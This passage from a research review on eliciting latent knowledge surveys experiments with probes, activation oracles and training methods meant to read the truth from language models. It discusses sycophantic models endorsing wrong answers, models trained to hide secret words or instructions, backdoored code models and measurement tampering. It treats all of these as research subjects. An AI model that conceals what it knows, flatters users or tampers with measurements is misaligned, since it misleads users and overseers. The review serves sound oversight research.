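Performance fell most for the distractions that stood out most to the model. A separate test used political statements that the methods could sort by factual accuracy or by political leaning. The prompt specified which one to use, but most methods sorted by leaning either way, so they did badly when the goal was accuracy.

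Canavan and colleagues found two more weaknesses. Some methods need a mixture of true and false examples, but in practice nearly all the examples may be of one kind, such as harmless computer commands when the aim is to find malicious ones. Methods can also be overconfident on questions that have no clear answer, such as whether a political value is right. No method handled all three difficulties reliably. Combining unsupervised methods with labelled easy cases sometimes helped, as did combining several predictors, but neither helped consistently.

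These results matter for ARC's argument because what people believe could easily be more prominent in a language model than what is true. However, the experiments used prompts and linear probes, and the researchers chose distractions that would cause trouble. The results show that true labels on easy questions can fail to pick out truth on harder ones, but not how often this would happen with a reporter trained on varied questions.

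### Training under several standards of oversight

Two small experiments in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* test whether a model trained with descriptions of its evaluators can extrapolate to a better evaluator than any in training.

The first study fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on political writing with a progressive or conservative slant. The examples had correct slant labels in one version, shuffled labels in another, and no labels in a third. At test time, the researchers asked for unbiased responses, and another language model judged even-handedness by comparing the responses to opposing prompts. The model trained with correct labels was even-handed in 64.8% of cases, against 49.4% with shuffled labels and 49.8% with none. The original model scored 82.0%, so correct labels prevented slightly less than half of the drop in even-handedness that occurred without them.

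This problem is easier than ARC's. The training data had slants on both sides, so an unbiased response lies between kinds of writing the model had already seen. An evaluator who knows everything the predictor knows, however, is outside the range of human evaluators.

The second experiment comes closer. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct checked users' answers to one-digit addition problems, and half of the answers were wrong. Before training, the model was already strongly sycophantic, agreeing with users who were mistaken. Its reported accuracy of 52.6% and false agreement rate of 47.4% add up to 100%, which suggests that it endorsed nearly every wrong answer. Training gave a reward of 1 for rejecting a wrong answer and *s* for endorsing it, with *s* ranging from 0.5 to 1.5. The prompt gave the evaluator's "suggestibility", which was *s* as a percentage of its maximum. Training covered levels from 33%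 to 100%, and the test used 0%.

With correct labels, false agreement averaged 21.6%, compared with about 48% for models trained without labels or with shuffled ones. Six of the nine training runs with correct labels learned to respond strongly to the label, but three remained sycophantic.

The reward explains why the models without labels hardly changed. The average value of *s* was 1, so always agreeing and always telling the truth earned the same average reward, apart from a bonus for varied responses. This is much like the tie between ARC's two reporters.

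Correct labels broke the tie because truthful answers received more reward whenever *s* was below 1, as it was in half of the training examples. At the test level of 0%, the model only had to keep doing what training had rewarded at levels from 33% to 67%. In the SmartVault, no evaluator in training rewards the truth about tampering that nobody can detect, so success in this experiment is weak evidence about that case.

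In the paper, Harris and colleagues also worry that a model might treat the label as a clue to which real evaluator will score it, and then ignore a description that fits no real evaluator. They think the model would take the description at face value to some extent, but they are uncertain.

### Reading the truth inside a model

Even if a model's answers follow its labellers' mistakes, its activations may still contain the truth. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues tested this with models they had trained to give wrong answers in one context.

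"Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models" describes 96 "quirky" models, made by fine-tuning eight language models on each of 12 sets of questions. The training answer was correct if the prompt contained the name Alice, and followed a mistaken rule if it contained the name Bob. On addition questions, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he accepts 23 + 45 = 78 and rejects 68. Bob's errors are predictable, like those of ARC's labellers.

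The researchers then trained linear probes to recognise correct answers in Alice's contexts and tested them in Bob's. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random true statement higher than a random false one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best method recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between Bob's untruthful contexts and Alice's truthful ones. In the hardest test, the probe was trained only on Alice's easy questions and tested on Bob's hard ones. It scored 0.79, compared with 0.53 for a probe that followed Bob's answers and 0.87 for one trained on Alice's, so it recovered about 75% of the gap.

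The experiment contains a version of ARC's tie. In Alice's contexts, the correct answer and the model's output are the same, so the training labels don't determine which of the two a probe will follow. In these models, the choice of layer affected which one a probe followed in Bob's contexts. Probes on the middle layers mostly followed the correct answer, but some on later layers followed the output. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer where a probe did nearly as well as on the best layer, measured only on the kind of data it was trained on.

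Unsupervised probes rarely followed the output, but they were less accurate overall. They recovered 54% of the gap on the hardest test when fitted to Alice's easy questions. Fitting them to all the questions, the expected advantage of not needing labels, cut this to 15% for one method and 36% for another. Varied wording also reduced recovery. For one model, the average across methods fell from 63% with a single format to 41% with a mixture.

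The researchers also tried to detect untrustworthy answers without working out the correct ones. They recorded the typical pattern of probe outputs on Alice's easy questions and measured how far each new example departed from it. The best detectors separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95. This statistical method is similar to the mechanistic anomaly detection that ARC proposed, but it is simpler and does not require an explanation of the model's behaviour.

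These are real successes, but training had taught every quirky model the correct answers in Alice's contexts, so it isn't surprising that the models still represented the correct answers in Bob's. Alice was also never wrong, so a probe that followed what she would say would have passed every test. The experiment can therefore distinguish a probe that follows the truth from one that follows a bad labeller's beliefs, but not from one that follows the best labeller's.

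Mallen and colleagues also describe a 2023 benchmark for measurement tampering by Roger and colleagues that resembles the SmartVault more closely. Its models learn to predict proxies for an outcome, which correspond to the vault's sensors. Researchers then train probes or fine-tune models on examples where the proxies are accurate, and test whether the predictions of these probes and models still match the outcome when the proxies are wrong. Because nobody teaches these models the true outcome, the set-up is more realistic in one way, but a failure is harder to interpret, since the model may not have represented what happened.

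More discouragingly, Wen and colleagues found that a probing method did no better than chance at detecting wrong answers from their own RLHF models. The same method had detected deliberately planted flaws almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 99.3%, in a model that other researchers had trained to write faulty programs when it saw a trigger. The RLHF models may have had no internal sign that their answers were wrong, or the probe may have missed it. Either way, the method's success on planted errors didn't carry over to errors that arose in ordinary training. Results from the quirky models may not carry over either, because their errors were also planted.

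Researchers still use quirky models as a test. *MechELK* (2026) evaluates a method based on a model's internal features on quirky models, among others, and uses models with up to 70 billion parameters. Other work has moved from probes that give a single score to systems that answer in words. For example, *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona inside the model and gives that persona access to the model's internal states.

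### Activation oracles as reporters

An activation oracle is probably the closest thing yet to ARC's reporter. It is a language model that receives another model's activations and answers questions about them in ordinary language. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues trained oracles on about a million examples. These were questions about hidden instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text, and exercises in predicting the words before or after a passage.

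To pass an activation *v* to the oracle, the researchers put a placeholder in its prompt and changed the oracle's own activation *h* at that position:

*h′* = *h* + ‖*h*‖ × *v* / ‖*v*‖

This rescales *v* to the same length as *h* and adds it, so activations from different sources have a similar influence. The question follows in the prompt as ordinary text.

Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models trained to withhold information. One task used 20 models trained to give hints about a secret word without ever stating it. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) had found that, in earlier models of this kind, both interpretability methods and methods that use only the model's outputs could recover the word. On the 20 later models, the activation oracle was right 21% of the time and the best earlier interpretability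 method 4%. On another task, in which models followed encoded instructions that they would not reveal, the oracle scored 59% and the best earlier interpretability method 52%. On two of three such tasks, the oracles matched or beat the best methods that used only outputs.

The oracles had never trained on activations from models with secrets, so this is substantial generalisation. But an oracle that misses the secret word four times in five isn't a reliable reporter. It also doesn't indicate when it is guessing, because its training didn't include expressing uncertainty.

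An oracle can also do well without reading a model's knowledge, by reconstructing the text the model was processing and answering from that text alone. Researchers call this text inversion. It has the same structure as the human simulator. If the answer is evident from the text, a text-inverting oracle and a faithful one give the same answer.

One test separates them by asking about facts that never appear in the text. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on biographies of 100 invented people, including facts such as each person's favourite food. They gave the models only a person's name and asked the oracle about that person. With open-weight models, the oracle's accuracy rose from about 5% without oracle training to about 14% with it. With Claude Haiku 3.5, it was 35%. The fine-tuned models themselves correctly answered more than 80% of open questions about these facts.

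The oracles therefore extract some information that text inversion can't supply, though much less than direct questioning of the models does. Part of the shortfall may be because the models' activations didn't represent the facts robustly. The models' accuracy dropped almost to chance when researchers rephrased the same questions as yes-or-no questions.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) confirms that text inversion makes oracles hard to evaluate. It also finds faults in two parts of the standard training data, the conversations about hidden instructions and the task of predicting nearby words. Its fixes include better conversations, activations from several layers at once, and text produced by the model. The paper describes these fixes as partial and predicts that the largest gains will come from a better unsupervised training task.

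Secret words and invented biographies are also simpler than what a model learns in normal training. Karvonen and colleagues note that their models differed from the originals in only a few ways, and that realistic training makes richer changes.

### The limits of known answers

All these tests need an answer key. Mallen and colleagues say they couldn't run their experiments on questions that human experts can't answer, because they would have had no answers to score the probes against. A common compromise is "sandwiching", in which less knowledgeable people or models supply the training labels and experts supply the answer key. Weak-to-strong experiments have the same structure, with a small model supplying the training labels.

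Sandwiching can distinguish a truthful reporter from one that simulates the novice, but not from one that simulates the expert. In the SmartVault, no expert could write the answer key for attacks that depend on facts only the predictor has learned.

If a reporter answers 1,000 randomly chosen questions without a mistake, the experimenters can be about 95% confident that its error rate on such questions is below 0.3%. Testing it on more questions of the same kind wouldn't show how often it errs on questions that the experimenters could never have included.

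An answer key can sometimes come from records, such as a hidden camera's readings, instead of expertise. But a reporter that predicts the hidden readings would also pass, and adding sensors to improve the labels has the same weakness.

Pretraining makes questions with known answers an easier test than they appear. Burns and colleagues point out that their language models had probably seen many similar questions with human answers, whereas knowledge beyond human ability would never have appeared in that form. They partly addressed this by using image models pretrained without labels. A weak classifier with 56.6% accuracy supervised a student that reached 64.2%. Training on true labels gave 74.9%, so the student recovered 41.5% of the gap between the weak classifier and that result. The student had not seen the categories named during pretraining, but people could still check every image.

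The stress tests by Canavan and colleagues can rule methods out, although no test of this kind can certify one. If a method misses the truth when the experimenters know the answers, they have no reason to trust it when they don't. Burns and colleagues also suggest making successes more informative by having schoolchildren supervise the strongest available models. Adults would still know the answers, but the supervisors' mistakes would be human ones, of a kind that the model had learned to predict from human text.
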